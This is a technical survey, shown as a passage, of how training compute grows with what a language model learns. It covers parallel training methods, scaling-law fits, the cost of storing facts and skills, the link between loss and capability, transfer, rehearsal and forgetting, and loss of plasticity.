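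Liu and colleagues make one direct claim about training, that in reinforcement learning a program generally has to play through a model's actions one after another to get an unbiased estimate of how well its policy performs. That sets a minimum time for one rollout, but it doesn't limit how many rollouts can run in parallel or determine how many updates the model needs. They also note that programs can cut rollouts short and estimate the rest, which often works well in practice. The hypothesis could affect other training indirectly, because if better models need more layers in sequence, the shortest possible training step gets longer.

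### Parallelizing across layers and across time

Some researchers have tried to run a network's layers in parallel within a training step, instead of one after another. In a residual network, each layer changes its input only modestly, so a program can guess the input to every block of layers and run all the blocks at once. It then passes corrections through a coarser network with fewer layers, and repeats the process until each block's output closely matches the input guessed for the next. In *Layer-Parallel Training of Deep Residual Neural Networks*, Günther, Ruthotto and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers this way about as well as with the ordinary method, and faster when the networks were very deep and there were enough processors. The repetitions add arithmetic, so the method makes sense only for developers with spare processors.

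Recurrent networks have a longer sequence to break, because they read a text one token at a time and update an internal state after each. If the update is linear,

new state = *a* × old state + *b*

then two updates in a row make another update of the same form. A computer can therefore combine neighboring updates in pairs, then combine the pairs, and get through 1,024 tokens in 10 rounds. For updates that aren't linear, it can guess all the states, replace each update with a linear approximation near the guess, solve the linear version in this way, and repeat.

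Lim and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Parallelizing Non-linear Sequential Models over the Sequence Length* to train recurrent models more than 10 times as fast. In 2025, Danieli and colleagues at Apple used a related method to train recurrent language models with 7 billion parameters, which predicted text about as well as Transformers of similar size. The number of repetitions depends on the model. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (2025) shows that this number stays small when errors in the state die out over time. In a chaotic model, where errors grow, the parallel method may save no time.

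These methods shorten a training step but don't reduce the number of steps. In principle, the same approach could work across steps. When the loss is a parabola, each gradient descent update is linear in the parameters, so pairing would reduce a million steps to 20 rounds. But for a model with *N* parameters, *a* is a table with *N*² entries. For a billion parameters, multiplying two such tables in the ordinary way takes 2 × 10²⁷ operations, more than ten million times the compute of training the model on 20 billion tokens.

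Shu and colleagues (2024) avoid such tables in *OptEx*. Their program predicts future gradients from past ones, so several processors can work on successive steps at the same time. They proved a speed-up that grows with the square root of the number of processors, so 100 times as many processors would make training about 10 times as fast.

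## How does the cost of learning grow with the amount learned?

The compute a model needs grows faster than the amount it learns, but how much faster depends on how one measures learning. Halving a language model's reducible loss takes roughly 50 to 90 times the compute. Storing twice as many facts takes about 4 times the compute if the model uses all its parameters on every token. According to one theory, mastering twice as many skills takes slightly more than 4 times the compute. These figures compare models trained from scratch, and the compute an already trained model needs to learn one more fact may be different.

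### The first power laws for loss

In 2017, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu measured how error falls with data in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, cut each data set into nested portions that roughly doubled in size, looked for the best model for each portion, and tested all of them on the same held-out data. The whole project took about 50 years of chip time. In every field the error followed a power law:

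error ∝ 1 / examples^β

Theory had mostly predicted a β of 0.5 or 1, but the measured values lay between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error takes 4 times the data with a β of 0.5, about 7 times with 0.35, about 225 times with the 0.128 measured for German–English translation, and about 20,000 times with 0.07. Better model designs lowered the whole error curve but didn't make it steeper, so they saved the same proportion of data at every scale.

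Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) extended this to compute in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a language model's loss falls with the number of parameters *N* as *N*^−0.076 when data are plentiful, with the amount of training data *D* as *D*^−0.095 when the model is large enough, and with compute *C* as *C*^−0.050 when the developer divides compute optimally between model size and data. With the last exponent, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

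They also advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In their fit, a developer with 100 times the compute should use 29 times the parameters but only 3.5 times the data.

### The compute-optimal split

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

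loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss that would remain with an infinite model and infinite data. The parameter term, *A*/*N*^α, is the loss added by using a finite model, and the data term, *B*/*D*^β, is the loss added by using finite data. These two terms sum to the reducible loss.

At a fixed compute of 6*ND*, one percent more parameters means one percent fewer tokens. The extra parameters lower the parameter term by α percent of its size, and the missing tokens raise the data term by β percent of its size. At the best split the two changes cancel:

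α × *A*/*N*^α = β × *B*/*D*^β

The two terms therefore stay in a fixed ratio as compute grows. Combining this with *ND* = *C*/6 gives

*N* ∝ *C*^(β/(α+β))

*D* ∝ *C*^(α/(α+β))

reducible loss ∝ *C*^(−αβ/(α+β))

The reducible loss halves when both its parameter term and its data term halve. Halving the parameter term takes 2^(1/α) times the parameters, and halving the data term takes 2^(1/β) times the data. Compute grows by the product of these two factors.

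| | Original fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| *A* | 406 | 482 |
| *B* | 411 | 2,085 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent on compute | −0.155 | −0.178 |
| To halve the reducible loss: parameters | × 7.7 | × 7.3 |
| To halve the reducible loss: data | × 11.4 | × 6.6 |
| To halve the reducible loss: compute | × 88 | × 49 |

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI published the corrected fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. DeepMind had not released its measurements, so they recovered about 240 data points from a graph in DeepMind's paper. The published formula fitted these points badly, and its margins of error were so narrow that DeepMind would have needed over 600,000 training runs to justify them. A DeepMind researcher later explained that the fitting program had stopped too early.

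The correction also changes the best way to split compute between parameters and training tokens. For the compute used to train DeepMind's Chinchilla model, about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, the original formula gives an optimum of 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, while the corrected one gives 72 billion and 1.3 trillion. DeepMind relied on two other methods and trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a DeepMind model four times its size that was trained with similar compute on far less text. The common rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from this work.

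Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) traced the disagreement with the older advice to three details of the OpenAI study. The study did not count the computation in the model's last layer, used a warm-up that was too long for small models, and did not adjust the optimizer's settings to the model's size.

Halving the reducible loss makes training take longer, even with unlimited chips. Under the corrected fit, it requires 6.6 times the data. Training on that much more data takes about 2.7 times as many steps, according to Zhang and colleagues' law for the critical batch size, and the steps have to run in sequence.

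### A million times or fifty times?

The 2020 law and the 2024 fit give such different estimates of the compute needed to halve the loss mainly because the 2020 estimate is for the total loss and the 2024 estimate is for only the reducible part. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formula has no *E*, so it treats the whole loss as reducible. The 2024 fit predicts the same rate of improvement at about 10²⁰ FLOP, when the reducible part is still more than a quarter of the total. Above that, it predicts slower improvement. At the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, it gives a reducible loss of about 0.075, on top of the 1.82 that no model can remove. Ten times the compute would lower the total loss by 1.3 percent, compared with 11 percent under the 2020 law. This is a long extrapolation from much smaller models trained on different text, so the exact figures are unreliable.

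The weak point of any such estimate is the value of *E*, which nobody can observe directly. A higher *E* with a steeper curve can fit the same data about as well. Schaipp's law, for instance, fitted best with *E* at zero. Total loss is easier to compare across studies. In the DiLoCo tests of Charles and colleagues (2025), a 0.3 percent higher loss was equivalent to losing about 6 percent of the compute, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.05, the same as in 2020.

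Other recent work supports the law's general shape but not universal constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the model sizes in the DeepMind paper are ambiguous by up to 15 percent, but that the main results hold despite this. *Predictable Scale: Part II, Farseer* (2025), based on about 1,000 language models, found that the benefit of extra data depends on the size of the model, which a single β can't express. In its fit, the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute instead of staying near 20.

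The exponent may also improve as methods change. Hestness and colleagues found that better designs shifted the curve without changing its slope, but Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points to innovations that save little compute in small runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a mixture-of-experts design is worth 1.1 times the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times at 10²⁵. If the advantage grew steadily in between, the exponent on compute would be about 11 percent larger, and halving the reducible loss would still take about 33 times the compute, instead of 49.

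### Facts and the square law

Loss is an average over everything in the text, so it doesn't show how many facts a model knows. One can measure that knowledge in bits. For example, specifying one birthday out of 365 takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits.

In *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits of knowledge a language model can store. They trained models on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. Models trained on each fact about 1,000 times could store about 2 bits per parameter, across a wide range of model sizes and shapes. Models trained on each fact only 100 times could store about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than Allen-Zhu and Li estimate English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined.

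In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on random sequences, which have no patterns and so can be predicted only by memorizing them. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. It is not surprising that this is higher than the figure for the biography models, which also had to learn English and attach each detail to the right person. Doubling the number of digits stored for each parameter raised capacity only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. For both kinds of data, capacity was roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

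From there the cost follows in three lines:

parameters = facts × bits per fact / capacity per parameter

tokens = facts × exposures × tokens per fact

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens ∝ facts²

Suppose a fact contains 10 bits, takes 10 tokens to state and needs 1,000 exposures, and the model stores 2 bits per parameter.

| Facts | Parameters | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5 billion | 10 trillion | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
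| 10 billion | 50 billion | 100 trillion | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Learning ten times as many facts takes a hundred times the compute, because the computer has to run each mention of a fact through a model large enough to hold all the facts. The average compute per fact therefore rises in proportion to the number of facts.

Training on each fact fewer times saves compute, but compute still grows with the square of the amount learned. Cutting exposures from 1,000 to 100 halves the capacity per parameter, so the model has to be twice as large, but it needs a tenth of the tokens. Learning the same facts therefore takes a fifth of the compute. A developer who only cares about training compute should prefer a larger model with fewer exposures per fact, though a larger model takes more compute to run afterward.

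Real text contains more useless material than the invented biographies. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven eighths of the training tokens with useless text. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model's capacity for those facts was about one twentieth of what it was without the filler. Adding the source's name to the useful texts recovered much of the lost capacity.

Ordinary text mentions some facts constantly and others hardly ever. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents relevant to each question in a trivia test. BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when around 10 documents were relevant and more than 55 percent when 10,000 were. If each new fact is rarer than the last, the tokens needed grow faster than the number of facts, and the compute grows faster than the square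 of that number.

### Storage that costs less to train

The square law assumes that every parameter is used to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token but can still store facts in all of them. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, a model with 32 experts used 8.8 percent of its parameters per token, yet an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters stored only 1.3 times as much. To learn the same facts from the same number of exposures, the mixture-of-experts model would need about a ninth of the compute.

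That saving is a constant factor if the share of active parameters stays the same, so learning ten times as many facts still takes a hundred times the compute. To avoid this quadratic growth, a developer would have to add experts while keeping the number of active parameters fixed. Compute would then grow only with the number of tokens, in proportion to the number of facts. The memory to hold the experts would still have to grow, along with the number of chips that exchange tokens.

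Lookup tables take this further. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) at Meta gave language models large tables of trainable entries, of which each token uses only a few. These models outperformed ordinary models that used more than twice as much compute. The advantage was largest on factual questions. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), from DeepSeek, describes a table in which the model looks up short sequences of tokens. A 27-billion-parameter model with such a table outperformed a mixture-of-experts model with the same total parameters and the same compute.

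A system can also store facts outside the model. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) connected a language model to a database of 2 trillion tokens and matched GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 25 times as many parameters, on a collection of text-prediction tests. Adding a document to a database takes one write instead of hundreds of exposures during training, so the work grows in proportion to the amount stored. But the system then has to find the right passage for each question, and the model has to interpret it well enough to use it.

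### Rarer skills cost more

Predicting text takes skills as well as facts. In *Intuitions on Language Models*, Wei (2024) described it as learning millions of tasks at once, from grammar and world knowledge to guessing where a comma goes. If a few of these tasks come up constantly and most rarely, the order in which a model learns them could explain why loss follows a power law.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, and that a model needs a certain number of examples to learn one. They rank the skills from the most common to the rarest and assume that the skill at rank *k* helps on a share of tokens proportional to 1/*k*^(1+*a*). To learn the first *n* skills, a model then needs

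parameters ∝ *n*

tokens ∝ *n*^(1+*a*)

compute ∝ *n*^(2+*a*)

The number of tokens needed grows faster than *n* because the last skill is so rare that the model has to train on more text to get enough examples of it. The remaining loss comes from skills beyond rank *n*, and adding up their shares gives a loss proportional to 1/*n*^*a*.

In Pythia, a family of open language models, the loss fell as *N*^−0.083, so *a* would be 0.083. Learning twice as many skills would then take 4.2 times the compute and lower the loss by only 5.6 percent. The implied exponent on compute is 0.083/2.083, or about 0.04, close to the 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues measured.

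Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial puzzles built to involve separate skills, and it worked well. For real text, they used clusters of a model's predictions as a stand-in for skills, grouping predictions that called for similar parameter changes. The cluster sizes roughly followed a power law, but fell off more steeply than the theory implied. The method is crude, and no one knows how to count the skills in a language model.

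The theory also predicts that if the parameter exponent is *a*, the data exponent should be *a*/(1 + *a*). The corrected DeepMind fit has a parameter exponent of 0.348, so its data exponent should be 0.26, but it is 0.366. Before the correction, the predicted and fitted data exponents were much closer (0.25 and 0.285). Real skills probably differ in how many parameters and examples they need, which the simple version of the theory leaves out.

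There is better evidence that models do well on material that appears often in their training text. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a model's accuracy on a test rose with the frequency of the test's vocabulary in training text. Questions that use common words may also be easier, which could explain part of the correlation.

### The textbook bound

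Learning theory gives a simple reason why a more complicated skill needs more examples. Suppose a learner is looking for a rule that takes *b* bits to write down, so there are 2^*b* candidates. A candidate that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases gets *m* random examples all right with a probability below e^(−ε*m*). The chance that any bad candidate survives is therefore below 2^*b* × e^(−ε*m*). To push this chance below δ, the learner needs at most

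*m* = (*b* × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Learning a 1,000-bit rule with an error of 1 percent and a 1 percent chance of failure takes about 70,000 examples. A 2,000-bit rule takes about 139,000. Doubling the complexity doubles the number of examples, and if the number of parameters also doubles, compute quadruples, as it does for facts.

The formula assumes that some candidate is exactly right. With noisy data, the ε in the denominator typically becomes ε². These two denominators give the theoretical exponents of 1 and 0.5, respectively. For rules with adjustable real numbers, theorists replace *b* with the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Hestness and colleagues point out that such bounds are usually far too loose to predict how much data a real model needs.

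The bound also counts only relevant examples. If a skill comes up once in a million tokens, 70,000 examples take 70 billion tokens of ordinary text. A model could therefore learn each skill about as fast as textbook theory predicts and still improve slowly overall, because it takes so much text to provide enough examples of the rare skills.

### Do small drops in loss bring large gains in ability?

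Progress may remain affordable even though each halving of the loss takes 50 times the compute. The usual argument is that ability doesn't depend on loss in a simple way. If rare skills make up a tiny share of all tokens, a model could learn many of them while its loss barely changes. Small improvements also add up over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time, and one that gets each step right 99.5 percent of the time completes it 61 percent of the time.

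In November 2026, OpenAI released data that help to test this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI methods only harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor of text, and he proposes loss as a common measure of progress. A language model's loss is also called log-perplexity (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). OpenAI measured it on code from its own codebase, which members of the GPT-4.5 team said they use because they know it isn't in the public training data (quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5*).

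OpenAI took its measurements on base models, before reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his own company's curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after this first stage of training, but stresses that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, lists the losses of four OpenAI models next to their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

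| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 supports the objection. GPT-4.5's loss is only 0.028 lower per token, which raises the typical probability of the right token from 40.5 to 41.6 percent. Yet it scores 10 points higher, about what the best models gained in seven months at the recent pace. Over a text of 1,000 tokens, that difference in loss multiplies the probability of the whole text by e²⁸, which is more than a trillion. GPT-4.5 may also have had better training after the first stage, so its lower loss may not account for all 10 points.

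The gain from GPT-4o to o3 is larger, at 22 points, with almost no change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, according to oaoage: Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. The gap is wider still over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, and Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7 on the original index.

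A developer who looked only at ability and loss over time would therefore credit lower loss with gains that had other causes. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate these effects using 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. He predicted each model's capability score from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models. Lower loss could thus account for about half of the progress, plausibly between a quarter and two thirds. Large companies' closed models may behave differently.

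A given drop in loss doesn't seem to always bring the same gain in ability either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. If every drop of 0.028 added 10 points to Epoch AI's index, as between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the later rate would add more than 50 points a year. The index's trend for the best models is 16.6 points a year, and neither it nor the index of the research organization METR rose faster when the loss began falling faster, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which raises benchmark scores without changing the loss.

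Measurement problems could explain part of the break. Mowshowitz mentions that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which alters the loss per token even if the predictions are equally good. Newer models have probably also seen more code in training. But Ivanov corrected for tokenization and got much the same result with code, web pages and other text, so a focus on code probably doesn't explain the weak link between loss and ability.

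OpenAI plotted these losses against dates, so even a perfect measurement of them wouldn't show how much compute learning takes. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. Better methods must therefore have produced a good part of the recent improvement, and a graph against time can't separate their effect from that of more compute.

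## Does existing knowledge make further learning cheaper or dearer?

A model needs less training to learn new material that resembles what it already knows, but more if it also has to keep all its existing knowledge. By one estimate, a small pretrained model learns as much from 300,000 characters of program code as an untrained model of the same size learns from 140 million. But training only on new material tends to erase old abilities, so developers usually train the model on old material again, and the amount of old material grows with every update.

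Both effects follow from the way training changes the parameters. A training step on new text also changes the loss on any old text, by roughly

change in old loss ≈ −η × (old gradient · new gradient)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. If the gradients mostly agree, the step lowers both losses, which researchers call transfer. If they mostly disagree, the step raises the old loss and the model forgets.

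### Pretraining as a substitute for data

Developers usually train a language model on a broad collection of text first (pretraining) and then on a smaller set for a particular purpose (fine-tuning). Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much fine-tuning data the first stage replaces. They trained models to predict code in the programming language Python, some from scratch and some after pretraining on English text. For each fine-tuned model, they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They called this the effective data transferred. When Python was scarce, it followed

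effective data transferred = 19,000 × (Python characters)^0.18 × *N*^0.38

| Parameters | Python characters used | Characters replaced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| 40 million | 3 million | 215 million | 72 |
| 400 million | 300,000 | 341 million | 1,140 |

In the first row, the two powers are 9.7 and 774, and 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 is about 142 million. The paper's graph shows a ratio of about 1,000 for this case, so the formula can be off by a factor of two. Pretraining on a mix of text and other programming languages would replace nearly four times as much Python as pretraining on text alone.

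These savings don't include the compute used for pretraining. Pretraining used 24 billion characters of text, about 170 times as many as it replaced in the first row. It therefore saves compute overall only if many tasks share the pretrained model or the model already exists.

When there were more than 100 million characters of Python to train on, models with a million parameters even did worse after pretraining than when trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, though they did little tuning and thought large models might behave differently.

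Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, found a similar reversal at 2 billion parameters. They trained copies of a pretrained multilingual model on one language each. The copies started ahead of models trained from scratch but fell behind after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. No one has explained the reversal. In their fit, the compute at which it happens grows as *N*^1.65, where *N* is the number of parameters. Since compute is about 6*ND*, where *D* is the number of training tokens, the number of tokens grows as *N*^0.65, and a model ten times as large should keep its head start for about 4.5 times as many tokens.

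A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 10 to 15 points higher on a set of language tests when the prompt contained examples. Hernandez and colleagues extended their formula to a model of that size and estimated that pretraining alone helped as much as training on 370 million characters of Python. A prompt with 300 characters of examples would raise this to about a billion. They call the estimate speculative because it goes far beyond their measurements and treats examples in a prompt like fine-tuning data.

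Learning from a prompt erases nothing, but the model has to process the examples again for every question unless the system stores the intermediate results. Each pass through the examples takes about 2*N* operations per token, so three questions use as much compute as one training pass over the same examples.

### What rehearsal costs

Training a model on a new task can make it lose old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho et al., 2026) demonstrates this in a model with 2 million parameters, trained to add numbers, then to reverse their digits, sort them, and add modulo 1,000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. The new task's loss function contains no penalty for forgetting, so training changes the parameters in whatever way helps with that task, even if this harms earlier ones.

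Mixing old examples into the new batches prevents much of this. Researchers call it rehearsal or replay. To see what it costs, suppose that knowledge arrives in 100 equal portions, and that training the model on one portion costs 1 unit. Without rehearsal, every update costs 1. Full retraining on everything so far costs *k* at the *k*th update, for a total of

1 + 2 + … + 100 = 100 × 101 / 2 = 5,050

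If a share ρ of each batch is old material, an update takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps, or twice as many when half the batch is old. A developer could instead rehearse a tenth of all the old material in each update, which would take 1 + (*k* − 1)/10 units. The last column of the table assumes that the model grows in proportion to what it has to store, starting from a size at which each portion takes 1 unit.

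| Method | Cost of the 100th update, fixed model | Total, fixed model | Total, growing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining every time | 100 | 5,050 | 338,350 |
| Full retraining after every tenth portion | 100 | 550 | 38,500 |
| Rehearsing a tenth of all old material | 10.9 | 595 | 38,380 |
| Half of every batch old | 2 | 199 | 10,099 |
| No rehearsal | 1 | 100 | 5,050 |

If half of every batch is old material, the compute per update stays constant for a fixed model, but each old portion gets less rehearsal as more portions accumulate. At the 100th update, each old portion gets about 1 percent of a pass. Rehearsing a tenth of all the old material at every update avoids this, but each update then takes more compute than the last, and the total eventually grows with the square of the number of portions, as it does with full retraining.

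Rehearsal, or further training on old data, can work surprisingly well even when it is thin. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on web pages from 2013, then updated them with 113 later collections, roughly one per month. The most successful method on general web text gave half of each update to older pages and gradually lowered the learning rate. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way on 440 billion tokens roughly matched a series of seven models retrained from scratch about every two years, which used 1.16 trillion tokens and 2.6 times the compute. Its loss on older pages was 0.002 lower than that of a reference model trained on all the months together, whereas without rehearsal it was 0.058 higher.

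Continual training saves compute only if a developer needs many up-to-date models. The last of the seven retrained models used only 220 billion tokens, so a developer who needed one model at the end could have trained it from scratch with half the compute of the continual run. The retrained model also averaged slightly higher on 22 general tests, scoring 50.6 against 49.3 for the continually trained model.

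Too much rehearsal slows new learning. When Li and colleagues gave each month of data so far an equal share of a fixed training budget, the newest month got less than 1 percent by the end, and the model did worse on recent pages. *Replay on Demand* (2026) instead sets the amount of rehearsal by how much the loss has risen since pretraining. This greatly reduced forgetting compared with training for the same number of steps without rehearsal.

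Developers could also spend the extra compute that replaying old text requires on a larger model instead. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) compares these options for models of 99 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on English, French and German in turn, with 100 billion tokens of each. Making old text a quarter of each batch raised the compute per new token by a third, which was a better use of compute than enlarging the model. Raising the share of old text from a quarter to half was a worse use of compute than enlarging the model.

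Training on old material again can even help a model learn new material. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) gave models with 150 million parameters only 4 million tokens on a new subject. Mixing in general web text helped as much as having 1.09 to 1.87 times as many of those tokens, depending on the subject. They shortened pretraining to keep the total number of steps the same. In models with 8 billion parameters, replaying old data raised success at navigating websites by up to 4.5 percent and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2 percent.

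### Does a trained model learn worse than a fresh one?

Updating a model saves compute only if its old parameters are a good starting point. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) found that old parameters are often a poor one. In one experiment, an 18-layer image classifier was trained on half of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled photographs, until it stopped improving, and then on the whole collection. This warm-started model classified 74.4 percent of unseen photographs correctly, compared with 78.0 percent for a model trained on the whole collection from random parameters. On photographs of house numbers, an easier task, the gap was only 0.1 percentage points.

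Some learning rates and batch sizes closed the gap, but the warm-started model then took about as long to train as a fresh one, even without counting its first stage. A simple trick worked better:

starting parameters = λ × old parameters + small random numbers

After its old parameters were multiplied by a factor λ between 0 and 1 and a little random noise was added, the model performed about as well as one trained from scratch and still trained faster.

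The damage can build up over many updates. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave a network thousands of small tasks in a row. In each task, the network learned from 1,200 ImageNet photographs to distinguish two kinds of objects. The researchers tested it only on the current task, so falling accuracy meant that it was learning less well, whether or not it had forgotten earlier tasks. An earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear classifier.

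In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues added five classes of images at a time and kept training the network on all the earlier ones. Earlier training helped at first, but after 40 classes it hurt performance. With all 100 classes, the network was 5 percent less accurate than one retrained from scratch.

Many units in these networks had become almost inactive. Dohare and colleagues eliminated the loss of plasticity by resetting a few of the least-used units to random values during training, about one every 200 steps in the network's last layer. They concluded that the loss is a fault of standard training methods, not of neural networks themselves.

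Language models also lose plasticity, but large ones lose it much later. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each round, they trained a copy on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy. In the larger models, Vietnamese became slightly easier to learn at first and then harder. In the two smallest, it became harder after the first round.

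The amount of training before the decline grew as *N*^0.83, where *N* is the number of parameters. By this law, the decline would begin after 1.8 trillion tokens in a model with a billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 405B, it would begin after about 260 trillion, far more than the 15.6 trillion Meta used. But for a model with 8 billion parameters, it would begin after about 10 trillion, and Meta trained its smallest Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion. The first of these figures requires extrapolating model size by a factor of more than a thousand, but the law suggests that loss of plasticity is mainly a risk for small models trained for a very long time.

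Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a related problem in OLMo-1B. They took versions of the model saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens then did up to 3 percent worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before fine-tuning. It also did about 2 percent worse on school science questions. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

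The saved versions came from a single run with a falling learning rate, which could have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore trained models of 15 million to 90 million parameters to separate the effect of longer pretraining from that of the learning rate. Random parameter changes of the same size damaged a model more the longer it had been pretrained. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, so at some point the extra damage outweighs the benefit of longer pretraining.

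### Keeping old knowledge without the old data

Developers who fine-tune someone else's model often can't use its pretraining data to prevent forgetting, because the company that made the model hasn't released the data. Marek and colleagues used text generated by the model instead. Given only the marker that opens a text, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced passages much like ordinary pretraining text. They then trained it to write Verilog, a chip-design language, while penalizing changes in its predictions on those passages. This removed almost all the forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

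Rehearsal can also shorten training. Lowering the learning rate reduces forgetting too, but once the rate is low enough, halving it doubles the number of steps needed. In tests on models with 6 million parameters, rehearsal allowed a high learning rate without much forgetting, so the models reached the target loss sooner.

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) reduced forgetting without rehearsal. They found that the forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings (the parameters that score each possible next token) of tokens that the new text rarely used. A small change to the optimizer removed 39 to 68 percent of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable, with models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Correcting the same parameters after training recovered less than 5 percent, so the change has to be applied during training.

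Several studies found that reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than fine-tuning on example answers, which led some researchers to hope that it would avoid the problem. But *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports catastrophic forgetting with both methods in models that handle images and text.

### Similarity, capacity and the need to remember

Transfer helps most when the new material is similar to what the model has already learned. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) reports that pretraining reduced the data needed for all six tasks tested, most clearly for reading adult heart recordings, the task closest to the pretraining. Training on one language also helps a model learn another more, or at least interferes less, when the two share a script.

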